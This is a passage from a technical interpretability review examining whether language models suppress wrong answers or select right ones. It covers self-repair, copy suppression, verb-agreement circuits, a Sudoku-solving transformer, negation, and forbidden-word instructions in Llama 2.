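Part of this compensation is only a side effect of the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output is aligned with the rest of the stream makes the vector shorter, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and end up larger. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

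Ablations may be even harder to interpret in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tend to write partly opposing vectors on nearly every token of ordinary text. The correction depends on how strongly the previous layer wrote, so removing a layer's output should also weaken the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so its negative heads are not an instance of it.

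Ablation can therefore make both kinds of head look less important than they are. Removing a copying head makes the heads that suppress what it copied less active. Removing a suppressing head leaves the word strongly predicted, so the next suppressing head acts on it instead. McDougall and colleagues found that the other negative head, 11.10, often compensated for the loss of head 10.7 like this. Researchers can avoid much of this by holding later heads at their normal outputs while they remove an earlier one, which measures what the head does in the intact model. To judge how robust a rule is, they also need to measure what the model does when later heads are free to respond to the removal.

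### Copying comes before suppression

One theory from McDougall and colleagues is that negative heads form because a model first learns to repeat words from the text too readily and then learns to hold back. They suggested checking copies of models saved at different points in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin did something similar with the two-name task in Pythia models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

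The models start near chance at choosing between the two names, then get worse before becoming good at it. The 160M model's accuracy falls to 31.7% by step 2,000 of 143,000. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine other training runs at that size, which used a different random seed, data order or starting point. The 160M model's ordinary text prediction kept improving throughout.

At the low point, the model's most likely next token is neither the repeated name nor the right one in 98.7% of prompts. The repeated name has a probability of 2.4%, and the right name has 1.2%. The accuracy figure measures only which of the two names scores higher, so a low figure doesn't mean the model usually names the wrong person.

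Dahiya and Blondin first looked for heads that cause the wrong preference. On a separate set of prompts, they identified 21 heads in the 160M model whose removal helped the right name. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. To check that the heads copy names, they changed only the information that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3, so the heads raise the logit of whichever name they read.

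They also identified the attention head whose removal did the most harm in each finished model, and traced it back through training. In the finished 160M model, this head puts 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and directly lowers that name's logit. At the low point in accuracy, it puts less than 1% of its attention there and has almost no direct effect on the name's logit. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovers, that share is 85%.

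To test whether this head could correct the early preference, Dahiya and Blondin copied its finished weights into the model from the low point and changed nothing else:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the low point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy with the transplanted head | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Logit difference with the transplanted head | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
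| Logit difference at the end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of the improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered at most 10.7%. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 still left accuracy below chance, so training had changed what the head does, not just how strongly it does it. Selection also contributes. In the 410M model, adding the finished weights of eight heads that raise the right name's score increased the recovery from 67.9% to 88.1%.

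These results make it quite plausible that the model learns suppression as a correction to copying. Copying does harm before the suppressing head is active, and supplying that head early is enough to reverse the preference on most prompts. The same order appeared in two separately trained GPT-2 models, even though the suppressing head was in a different place in each.

Copying develops before suppression, but this does not show that copying caused suppression to develop. The models might learn one before the other because of the training data. Dahiya and Blondin point out that settling this would require changing how copying develops during training and seeing how suppression changes. The finished models also don't depend on a single suppressing head. Removing it lowers the logit difference by 1.6 to 2.7, but accuracy stays at 78% in the smallest model and 99% in the largest.

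It is also unclear whether the Pythia head works like either kind of head in GPT-2 Small. It attends to the second "John", as the S-inhibition heads do, but it also lowers the logit of "John" directly, whereas the S-inhibition heads work mainly through the name movers' queries. Lowering a name that other heads have copied resembles copy suppression, but that label fits only if the head attends to "John" because earlier layers are predicting "John". Dahiya and Blondin showed that the head's attention depends partly on the first feed-forward layer, through other parts that they could not identify. A fairly direct test would be to remove the copying heads from a fully trained model and check whether the suppressing head's attention to "John" drops.

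## How does a model keep to the rules of grammar and of a puzzle?

A writer can have John give a drink to John, however odd the sentence, but some rules allow no exceptions. "The keys to the cabinet is" is a mistake whatever the writer meant, and a Sudoku grid with two 7s in one row is not a solution. In both cases there are only a few options, two forms of a verb or nine digits, and it is easy to tell which ones break the rule. Models learn grammar from ordinary text, which mostly follows the rule without stating it, whereas the Sudoku model was trained only on puzzles and their solutions, written out one placement at a time.

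### A switch between two verb forms

After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". It has to detect that the subject, "keys", is plural, move that information to the last position and use it to change the verbs' logits.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced these steps in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. Using activation patching, they found that one attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect of any head at the last position. They then found the direction along which this head's output varied most across sentences. Singular subjects fell at one end and plural subjects at the other, so the head encodes the subject's number as a position along this direction.

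A neuron in the same layer reads this signal. Because the neuron is gated, its activation can be positive or negative. A plural subject makes the activation positive, which raises "are" and "were" and lowers "is", "has" and "was". A singular subject makes it negative, which reverses these effects.

Suppose that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "are", takes 0.5 from that of "is" and leaves "near" unchanged. An activation of 4 then adds 2 to "are" and takes 2 from "is", and an activation of −4 does the opposite. Centring the logits doesn't turn this into pure suppression or pure selection, because one form really does rise relative to the rest of the vocabulary while the other falls. Both effects come from the neuron's one output vector, so no ablation of the neuron could remove one and keep the other. For this neuron, the question of whether the model suppresses or selects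 has no one-sided answer. (The partition neurons in GPT-2 raise the same problem on a larger scale.)

The switch is imperfect, since the tokens it raises for singular subjects include a few plural verbs from other languages, such as the French "gardent". But it works across languages. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences, the model's average preference flipped from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it had the reverse effect. The model's top non-verb predictions hardly changed.

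Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five families of models. They patched each head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, then measured how far the right form's logit rose and how far the gap between the right and wrong endings recovered. Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the important heads matched best when the measure was the gap. English resembled these languages more in the third person singular, the only place where its ordinary verbs change.

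This fits a mechanism that handles the contrast between two forms. But it doesn't show which form the mechanism affects, because the main comparison used absolute values, so a head that raises the right form looked the same as one that lowers it. Gidi and colleagues also studied only attention heads, not neurons like the one in Gemma.

The way researchers search for a circuit can hide suppression too. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, built circuits for GPT-2 Small by adding attention heads one at a time and keeping those that improved accuracy. On prompts with a single name as the subject, a circuit of 12 heads scored 65%, compared with 70% for the full model. The circuit for the most complex prompts needed 125 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads pushed against the correct verb, and as Africa points out, a search that keeps only helpful heads will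 tend to miss them. The circuits are also weak evidence, since with plural subjects a circuit of 23 heads was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the full model was right 88% of the time.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller and better-tested circuit in Pythia-1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. The head then carries the signal to the last position, where the other eight act. The intact model favours the right verb by 3.48 in log-odds, or about 32 to 1. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages cut this to 0.76. Replacing them with activations from the same sentence, but with the subject switched between singular and plural, gave −2.29, so the model favoured the wrong verb. Nearly all of the head's effect runs along one of its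 256 dimensions.

Yao and colleagues chose part of the circuit by hand, and a second head also carries some of the signal, so this is the main route but not the whole mechanism. Some of the circuit's late neurons make the right verb less likely, much as the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small make the right name less likely. Gemma 2B also has a head that lowers the likelihood of the right verb.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) finds the same order of events when it analyzes features instead of neurons. Features in early layers detect the subject's number, and features in later layers promote verbs of that number. The circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("to the cabinet") and across a relative clause ("that the parents love") share over 85% of their features.

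### Is the singular a default?

The signal that feeds the two-way switch between singular and plural is asymmetric. In Pythia-1B, the ten neurons at the subject fire strongly on plural nouns, but they fire about as much on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders, which they used to find features in Pythia-70M that mark plural nouns. Lowering one of these features on a plural subject made the model prefer singular verbs, and raising it on a singular subject made the model prefer plural verbs, though less reliably. Features that mark singular nouns had less influence. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Linguists call such a system privative, meaning that one value has a mark and the other is the absence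 of that mark.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà's steering results for Gemma 2 2B fit the privative account, in which the model selects the plural in response to a signal and otherwise defaults to the singular. In Spanish, steering flipped the model's preference from plural to singular verbs, but in the other direction it only weakened the preference for singular verbs. On this account, the model detects only a plural signal in the noun, even though the neuron that acts on the verb may raise one form and lower the other.

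Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) found in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* that GPT-2 preferred the right verb by a wider margin when the subject was plural, in every sentence structure they tried. They suggested that the plural verb might be the default. English verbs, unlike nouns, usually take an "s" in the singular, so the plural is the plain form.

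Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked Pythia models of several sizes through ten training runs each. Before the models learned any agreement, they scored "is" above "are" whatever the subject was. With other verbs they scored the plural higher, as with "admire" over "admires". In each case the higher-scoring form was the one more common in the training text. The default verb form therefore seems to depend on the verb, at least early in training. The GPT-2 study used ordinary verbs such as "confuse" and "approve", whose plural form is more common, so its result need not contradict the finding that models mark plural nouns. That result does mean that a model can't get "confuses" just by leaving out the plural signal; something has to raise the score of "confuses" or lower that of "confuse".

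### When a nearby noun gets in the way

In "The slogan on the posters was designed", the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural. People and language models are both more prone to mistakes with sentences like this. A model might fail to block the plural signal from "posters" (failed suppression), or the singular signal from "slogan" might be too weak to determine the verb (weak selection). Failed suppression should make "were" more likely, and weak selection should make "was" less likely, so it helps to look at the two verbs separately.

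von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, did this with 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. They measured surprisal in bits, where each extra bit means that a word is half as likely. After "The slogan on the poster", the wrong verb was 7.2 bits more surprising than the right one, or about 150 times less likely. Changing "poster" to "posters" made the wrong verb 2.4 bits less surprising, so it became about five times as likely. The right verb's surprisal hardly changed. The models still favoured it, by about 30 to 1.

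This looks like failed suppression. "Was" should have lost some probability if the signal from "slogan" had faded, or if "posters" had partly flipped a two-way switch like the one in Gemma 2B. The intruding noun may therefore raise the probability of plural verbs without lowering that of singular ones as much. When the subject was plural and the noun in between was singular, the wrong verb gained only about 0.4 bits, as we would expect if singular nouns carry little or no number marking that could affect the verb.

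Weak selection probably also plays a part. Finlayson and colleagues found that putting a noun between subject and verb reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one, even when that noun had the same number as the subject. Two adverbs, which put just as many words between subject and verb, had little effect. A noun with the same number as the subject doesn't favor the wrong verb, so the subject's influence must have weakened, perhaps because the model also attends to the other noun. However, they measured the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, which can't show which verb's probability changed.

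Neither explanation covers every sentence. Von der Malsburg and Padó also tested relative clauses such as "The marine who the officers want to promote", where the distracting noun comes first. In ten of the 11 models, the right verb, "want", was *more* likely after "marine" than after "marines". If a leak from the singular noun had any effect, it should have made "want" less likely. The models also disagreed on other versions of this sentence, so the clear pattern with prepositional phrases may not hold for agreement errors in general.

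Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tried to produce the error on purpose by manipulating four heads in GPT-2 Small that consistently attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend only to "window", then checked whether the model favoured a continuation that suits a window ("dusty") or a woman ("amused"). On a scale from 0 (the model treats the window as the subject) to 1 (it treats the woman as the subject), the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly took the woman as the subject.

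Information about the subject must therefore also reach the end of the sentence by other routes. On the same measure, four heads chosen at random had as large an effect as the specialised ones in about 12% of simulations. The experiment tested the meaning of the next word, not the verb's number, but it shows that misdirecting the most obvious heads isn't enough to make the model select the wrong noun.

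During training, Michaelov and Arnett's models first preferred the more common verb form, then began following the nearest noun. At that stage they got better at sentences where that noun matched the subject and worse at many where it didn't. They improved on both only later. This resembles the name task, in which copying develops before suppression, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models learned to block the nearest noun or to use the subject more. Even well-trained models still make some errors. Pythia-1B chose the right verb for both members of 99.0% of sentence pairs by step 2,000 but only 94.8% at the end of training, and the remaining errors all involved a noun whose number differed from the subject's.

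### A Sudoku solver that stores what is ruled out

Every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine Sudoku grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 tokens for placing a digit in a cell, such as a 5 in row 1, column 1, and a few more for events like the start of a guess. On 150,000 new puzzles, it filled in 98.4% of the cells correctly and completed 97.5% of the grids without an error.

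They first used probes to find out how the model represents the grid. Probes for the digit in a given cell were right only about 80% of the time. In the middle layers, probes for whether a digit was already in a given row, column or box made no mistakes for any of the 243 combinations of digit and group. A digit is allowed in an empty cell if it is absent from all three of the cell's groups, and probes for the allowed digits were also perfect in layers 4 to 6. The model's state is therefore organised around the rules, particularly around which digits each group already rules out.

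To check that the model uses this information, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the internal vector to indicate that the digit the model was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. Making this edit at layer 4 lowered the placement's logit by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and changed the model's first choice in more than 99% of cases. The new first choice was a legal move on the original board in nearly three-quarters of cases.

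Attention heads in the middle layers apply the rules. Many of them concentrate on one box, or on three neighbouring rows or columns. A head that covers a column lowers a digit's score in every cell of that column if the digit is already there, and raises it if the digit is missing. Heads for rows and boxes do the same, so these heads both suppress forbidden digits and select permitted ones.

Ablation confirms the suppression. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of three heads with its average and measured the change in the logits of illegal placements, meaning digits that the row, column or box already contained:

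| Area the head covers | Change in illegal logits there | Change in a similar area elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Middle box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Without the head, illegal digits became more plausible, but only in the area that the head covers. This is what we would expect if the head suppresses illegal digits, and the test measured the logits themselves rather than a difference between two of them. The test didn't include legal placements, so the only evidence that the heads also raise the logits of missing digits is direct logit attribution.

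### One cell, from nine candidates to one

Take the cell at the centre of the grid. Suppose that its row already contains 1, 4, 6 and 7, its column contains 2, 7 and 9, and its box contains 3, 4 and 8. Only 5 is left. Suppose also that one head covers each group, and that it adds 1 to a missing digit and takes 1 from a digit that is present. (The real pushes vary in size, and several heads can share a group.)

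| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row head | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Column head | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Box head | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The row leaves five candidates, the column cuts these to three (3, 5 and 8), and the box removes 3 and 8, leaving 5. It also has the highest score, 2 points ahead of its nearest rivals. It would still lead by 1 if the heads only lowered the scores of digits (0 against −1) or only raised them (3 against 2). In this cell, then, lowering the excluded digits and raising the remaining ones have the same effect on the choice.

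The two differ in how they affect the choice of cell. The model's next token can be any placement on the board, so it has to choose a cell as well as a digit. Raising missing digits leaves every digit in this cell 3 points higher than lowering present ones does, which makes the model more likely to choose this cell.

Neurons in the final layer use the same kind of push to determine which cell the model chooses. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons, one or two for each cell, that fire when their cell has exactly one candidate left. Each neuron raises all nine digits of its cell, not just the remaining candidate, by almost exactly the same amount, about 3 logits on average, and barely affects the other cells. In the example, the neuron would raise the total for 5 from 3 to 6 and the next-highest totals from 1 to 4, so 5 would still lead by 2.

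Earlier layers have already picked out the digit, so the neuron doesn't have to. Just before the final feed-forward layer, the right digit ranked above the other eight in 98.8% of more than a million such cases. The heads determine which digit goes in the cell by lowering the scores of some digits and raising those of others, and the neuron then selects the cell.

Ablation supports this division of labour. On 1,000 boards with two cells that each had a single candidate, Kniazev and Fijalkow took the neuron for the cell that the model was about to fill and replaced its output with its average output. The right digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 59 percentage points, while the logit for the other cell's digit rose slightly. The drop in the logit is much larger than 3, probably because that figure comes from the neuron's output weights alone and doesn't include how strongly the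 neuron fires.

### Closed and open sets of options

Elimination works in Sudoku because each cell must hold one of only nine digits, so once the model has ruled out eight, the ninth must be right. A few heads can also do all the elimination, because each acts on many placements at once.

Elimination is much harder with an open vocabulary. Suppose all the options start with equal logits and a model lowers every option except one. With nine digits, lowering the other eight by 5 gives the remaining one a probability of 95%. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the model would have to lower each of the other 50,256 tokens by 13.8 for the same result. Raising the one token by 13.8 has the same effect, so this counts as selection once we centre the logits. If the model lowers only some of the wrong tokens, its default ranking determines which of the others is most likely. A model can therefore avoid a word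 by suppression alone, but it can't produce a particular word that way unless that word was already the most likely of those left.

Even in Sudoku, ruling out illegal digits doesn't always leave a single candidate. When simple deductions run out, the solver that produced the training solutions picks one of the cells with the fewest candidates and tries one of its remaining legal digits at random. Kniazev and Fijalkow traced the final step in only this one small model, and only for cells with a single candidate, so it is unclear how the model guesses.

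Subject-verb agreement helps a model choose between two forms of the same verb, such as "barks" and "bark". Within such a pair, lowering the score of one form and raising the score of the other both favour the same answer. Solinsky and Pakhomov found 367 such pairs among the verbs whose two forms are each a single token in Pythia's vocabulary. Agreement does little to narrow the wider choice of words. After "The dogs in the park", thousands of words could come next, including "bark", "sleep" and "near". One direction can work for many verb pairs at once, but other parts of the model still have to raise "bark" above all the other grammatical words.

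## How does a model work out what "not a gas" leaves?

Ruling out gases leaves iron, milk, sand and thousands of other substances, so a model completing "A substance that is not a gas is" still has to pick one. It can't do this by adding up each word's separate effect on the answer. Addition works for "The Colosseum is in the country of", an example from Zhou and colleagues, because "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely. But "not" can go in front of almost anything, so it doesn't favour any answer until the model combines it with "gas".

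### Two hypotheses

Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the probability of all substances and then lowers the probability of gases. Under the construction hypothesis, it first turns "not a gas" into something like "solid or liquid", which then raises the probability of words such as "iron". Construction is a form of selection because it works by making the permitted answers more likely. It is harder than copying a name, though, because the model has to derive the permitted answers from the category it should avoid.

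Earlier work gave some support to suppression. For example, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* found that models listing several answers suppress those already given. In that task, however, the answers to avoid are in the text, where copy suppression can act on them. The prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" doesn't contain the word "frog", so an attention head that attends to "amphibian" would have to suppress the members of the class as well as the word itself.

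Zhou and colleagues cite research on the human brain as support for construction, but one of the studies points towards suppression. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate phrases such as "not good" on a scale by moving a mouse. The cursor moved briefly towards "good" and then towards "bad", but never as far as it did for "bad" itself. Brain recordings also suggested that "not" weakens "good" without replacing it with "bad", and the researchers proposed a suppression mechanism.

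### Right direction, wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions and put each into four templates, making 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains a negation and the other an affirmation. For example, the designated right answer to "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" is "frog", and with "not" in place of "indeed" it is "dog". A model passes if it gives the right answer a higher logit than the other prompt's answer.

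They tested six open models of roughly 7 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. The models passed on 92 to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. For example, they complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet in 95 to 98% of pairs, the negation moved the gap between the two logits in the right direction. If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 after "indeed" and by 1 after "not", the negation has shifted the gap by 4, but "frog" still has the higher logit.

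Guessing would not produce such a consistent shift, even though accuracy is near 50%. When Zhou and colleagues substituted randomly chosen answer words 500 times, the average shift was never as large. The low accuracy also doesn't depend much on the choice of answers, since accuracy on negated prompts was still only 53 to 64% with logits averaged over several answers per prompt.

### The late heads that bring back "frog"

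These models do respond to "not", but something else often outweighs that response. Zhou and colleagues suspected attention heads in the later layers, so they switched off all attention from a chosen layer onwards, trying each layer as the starting point. In Llama 3.1 8B, starting at layer 17 of 32 worked best, raising accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other five models reached 64 to 69%, and in all six the best starting point was past the middle of the network. With attention switched off from that point, accuracy on affirmative prompts was close to its normal level.

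They call these shortcut heads, because the heads promote whatever usually goes with "amphibian", regardless of the "not". Reading Llama's answer from an intermediate layer, which skips the later layers, raised accuracy to only 53.6%. The late feed-forward layers therefore seem to help with negation, unlike the late attention heads.

The 67.8% is slightly inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts they reported results on. But picking the best of 32 layers is unlikely to explain the whole 17-point gain, and all six models improved. Switching off the shortcut heads removes only about a third of Llama's errors, and the model still gets nearly one in three negated prompts wrong.

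The shortcut appears to form early in training. In copies of OLMo 2 saved during training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply, then rose and levelled off, much as it did in the two-name task.

### From "gas" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues traced the useful part of the computation mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. In the early layers, information about "not" reaches the position of the word it negates. A probe at "gas" distinguished negated prompts from affirmative ones almost perfectly by layer 4.

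Patching experiments on another model give better evidence that models use this indirect route. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* tested questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" on Gemma 3 12B. The researchers replaced what the words "the capital of" received from "not" with what they receive in the ordinary question. This moved the gap between the two answers 15% of the way back to its value without negation. Replacing what the final position receives directly from "not" moved the gap only 1.3% of the way. *How Language Models Compute Negation* reports the same order of events in Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

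The signal also seems fairly general. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B with made-up words and found features at layer 10 that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike.

In the middle layers of Llama, attention heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs at the last position with those from the affirmative prompt, a few layers at a time, and counted how often the model's preference flipped. They also switched off attention in a sliding window of layers. Both methods picked out the layers around 14. (In the much smaller GPT-2, which has 12 layers, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, likewise traced negation mostly to a few heads in layers 4 to 6.)

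Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the heads' output to see what information it carried. The output raised the logit of "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

The last step happens in the feed-forward layers, roughly layers 17 to 25. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that favour the right answer more when the prompt is negated. One feature that is important on the prompt about things that aren't gases at room temperature makes "metal" and "silver" more likely. Another, on a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, makes "Windows" and ".exe" more likely.

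### Is construction really the larger part?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms, but mainly construction. Their key evidence comes from the ten tokens that attention raised most and the ten it lowered most in each of layers 10 to 18. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge whether the raised tokens were related to "not Y" (where Y is the negated phrase) and whether the lowered tokens were related to Y. At least one raised token was related to "not Y" in more than 80% of examples. A lowered token was related to Y in more than 30% of examples, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe".

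An example counted if just one of its 90 tokens matched, so even rare labelling errors could inflate the counts. If the labelling model wrongly accepted 2% of tokens at random, 84% of examples would have a match by chance (1 − 0.98^90). An error rate of 0.4% would give 30%. The counts are probably not just noise, because both peak at layer 14, where the interventions also had a large effect. But a small difference in how easily tokens match could account for much of the gap between the two counts.

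Such a difference is likely, since far more words relate to "not Y" than to Y. Under the labelling instructions, a word counted as evidence of "not Y" if it was an opposite of Y, was incompatible with Y, or strongly implied Y's absence. The instructions included a warning against doubtful cases, but in their worked example "Remaining" counted as evidence of "not biodegradable".

Words like "solid" raise a further problem. Opposites are closely related in meaning, so attention to "gas" might raise "solid" even without a "not". In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) identified heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose weights map words to their opposites. These heads also tended to raise opposites in sentences without negation, such as "This is a document about" followed by the word. Zhou and colleagues do not report the same count for the affirmative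 prompts, which would have shown how often "solid" turns up anyway.

The count for suppression is probably too low. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, so a head could lower the score of every gas somewhat without putting any of them among the bottom ten. A head could also suppress gases by no longer raising their scores, in which case no gas would have a negative score in the head's output.

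The features in the later layers are better evidence for construction, because Zhou and colleagues chose them by comparing negated prompts with affirmative ones. A feature that raises "metal" and favours the right answer more after "not" fits the construction hypothesis. However, they checked about 50 features in each of about 20 examples and found only 13 interpretable ones, spread over eight examples. The tokens that the features lower were mostly uninterpretable, which they take as a further sign that suppression is weaker.

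The interventions on attention don't depend on any labelling, so these objections don't apply to them. Middle-layer attention at the last position matters for negation, and late attention works against it. But neither result distinguishes between the two hypotheses, because Zhou and colleagues scored both by which answer had the higher logit. Switching off the layer 14 heads would hurt accuracy whether they had been raising the logit for "iron" or lowering the one for "oxygen". For the same reason, we can't tell whether the shortcut heads raise the logit for "frog" or lower the one for "dog". Reporting the two average logits separately would do much to settle both questions.

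These models therefore seem likely to construct something like "solid" from "not gas", at least some of the time. It is much less certain that this construction matters more than suppression.

### Following each answer separately

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* does measure the two answers separately, and it finds a larger role for suppression. The eight models in this study, all trained to follow instructions, often ignored the negation. When they had answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases. The rate was 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. ("What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd thing to ask, so a model may sometimes be treating the "not" as a slip.)

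In Gemma 3 12B, one head normally puts 36% of its attention on words like "Spain", from which the model retrieves "Madrid". This fell to 9% when the model handled the negation successfully, but only to 17% when it repeated its answer. The head suppresses the answer by attending less to the word from which the model retrieves it. Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and raise the scores of city names in general.

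The researchers also identified 256 neurons whose activity changes under negation in a way that favours the new answer. Resetting them to their values without the negation raised the original answer's log-probability by 4.05 and lowered the alternative's by 2.47. These neurons could be both suppressing the original answer and selecting the alternative, or only suppressing. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "Madrid" would lower the alternative's even if the alternative's logit didn't change.

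Doubling the neurons' change is more informative. It lowered the original answer's log-probability by 8.26 on average, a drop that makes an answer nearly 4,000 times less likely. The alternative also became less likely, by a factor of about three, which we would not expect if the neurons worked mainly by raising its probability. But doubling pushes the neurons beyond their normal range, so it is only a rough guide to what they normally do.

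Selection plays a part, but not quite as the construction hypothesis describes. The neurons tend to favour the same few answers within a category, whatever the original answer was. If they most favour Paris among cities, this works well for "What is not the capital of Spain?" but badly for the same question about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, models repeated the original answer more often when it was also the answer most favoured under negation.

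Both studies may be right about their own prompts. "Not a gas" rules out a whole class and has a ready-made opposite, "solid", which a model could learn to construct, whereas "not the capital of Spain" rules out a single city, and no word stands for all the others. Zhou and colleagues also used models without instruction training, unlike the other study.

The researchers then trained Gemma 3 12B to handle negation better, using several methods. One only lowered the original answer. Another raised an answer borrowed from a similar question. A third, direct preference optimisation, widened the gap between those two answers without specifying which should move. Their own method exaggerated the change that "not" already makes to the model's logits, more so when the model was confident of its original answer. On held-out questions of the kind used in training, the results were as follows:

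| Training | Answer changes under "not" | New answer is of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 91% |
| Lower the original answer | 100% | 54% | 75% |
| Raise another answer | 97% | 100% | 8% |
| Widen the gap between the two | 100% | 43% | 74% |
| Exaggerate the model's own change | 97% | 100% | 87% |

Variety is the share of answers in a category other than the most common one. Lowering "Madrid" removed that answer, but nearly half of the replacements were the wrong kind of answer. Raising alternatives kept the answers sensible, but the model gave the same one about nine times out of ten. When that favourite was the answer it should have avoided, the training made matters worse, reducing the share of changed answers from 34% to 19%.

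## What happens inside a model told not to say a word?

The instruction "don't say California" names the forbidden word, so the model doesn't have to work out what to avoid, as it must with "not a gas". In *Forbidden Facts*, researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 the start of a fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", and told it to complete the fact truthfully in one word without using a forbidden word. The forbidden word was either the right answer, "California", or an incorrect one, such as "Florida" or "floor".

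Forbidding the right answer made its odds more than 1,000 times lower, on average, than forbidding another word did. An answer with a 96% probability would fall to about 2%. The researchers kept only facts for which the odds fell at least 100-fold, so the average drop across all facts is probably smaller.

### The parts that lower the right answer

To find the source of this drop, they split the residual stream at the last position into 1,057 contributions: the starting vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and those of 32 feed-forward layers. In a run with a harmless ban, they replaced one contribution with the matching one from the run that forbade the right answer, then measured the change in the right answer's log-odds. Later parts of the model couldn't react to the swap, so self-repair did not affect the measurement.

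Swapping just the 35 most important parts (28 attention heads and 7 feed-forward layers) reduced the likelihood of the right answer as much as swapping all 1,057. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 needed 36 and 34 parts. Under a ban, some of the remaining parts make the right answer more likely, so the 35 match the net effect of all the parts, which is smaller than the combined effect of those that make it less likely.

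The weights suggest that the heads lower the right answer's score rather than raise another answer's. The ten most important heads put 20% of their attention on the forbidden word on average, compared with less than 1% for the rest, and most of them tend to lower the score of whatever word they attend to.

The model's replacement answers are even better evidence of suppression. Suppose that under a harmless ban it ranks "Football" first, followed by "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis". When "Football" is forbidden, the model usually answers "Tennis", the next-best option that isn't a variant of the banned word. We would expect this from suppression, but selecting a substitute would not particularly favor the runner-up. The suppression also covers "Futbol", which differs from "Football" by more than capitalization or ending.

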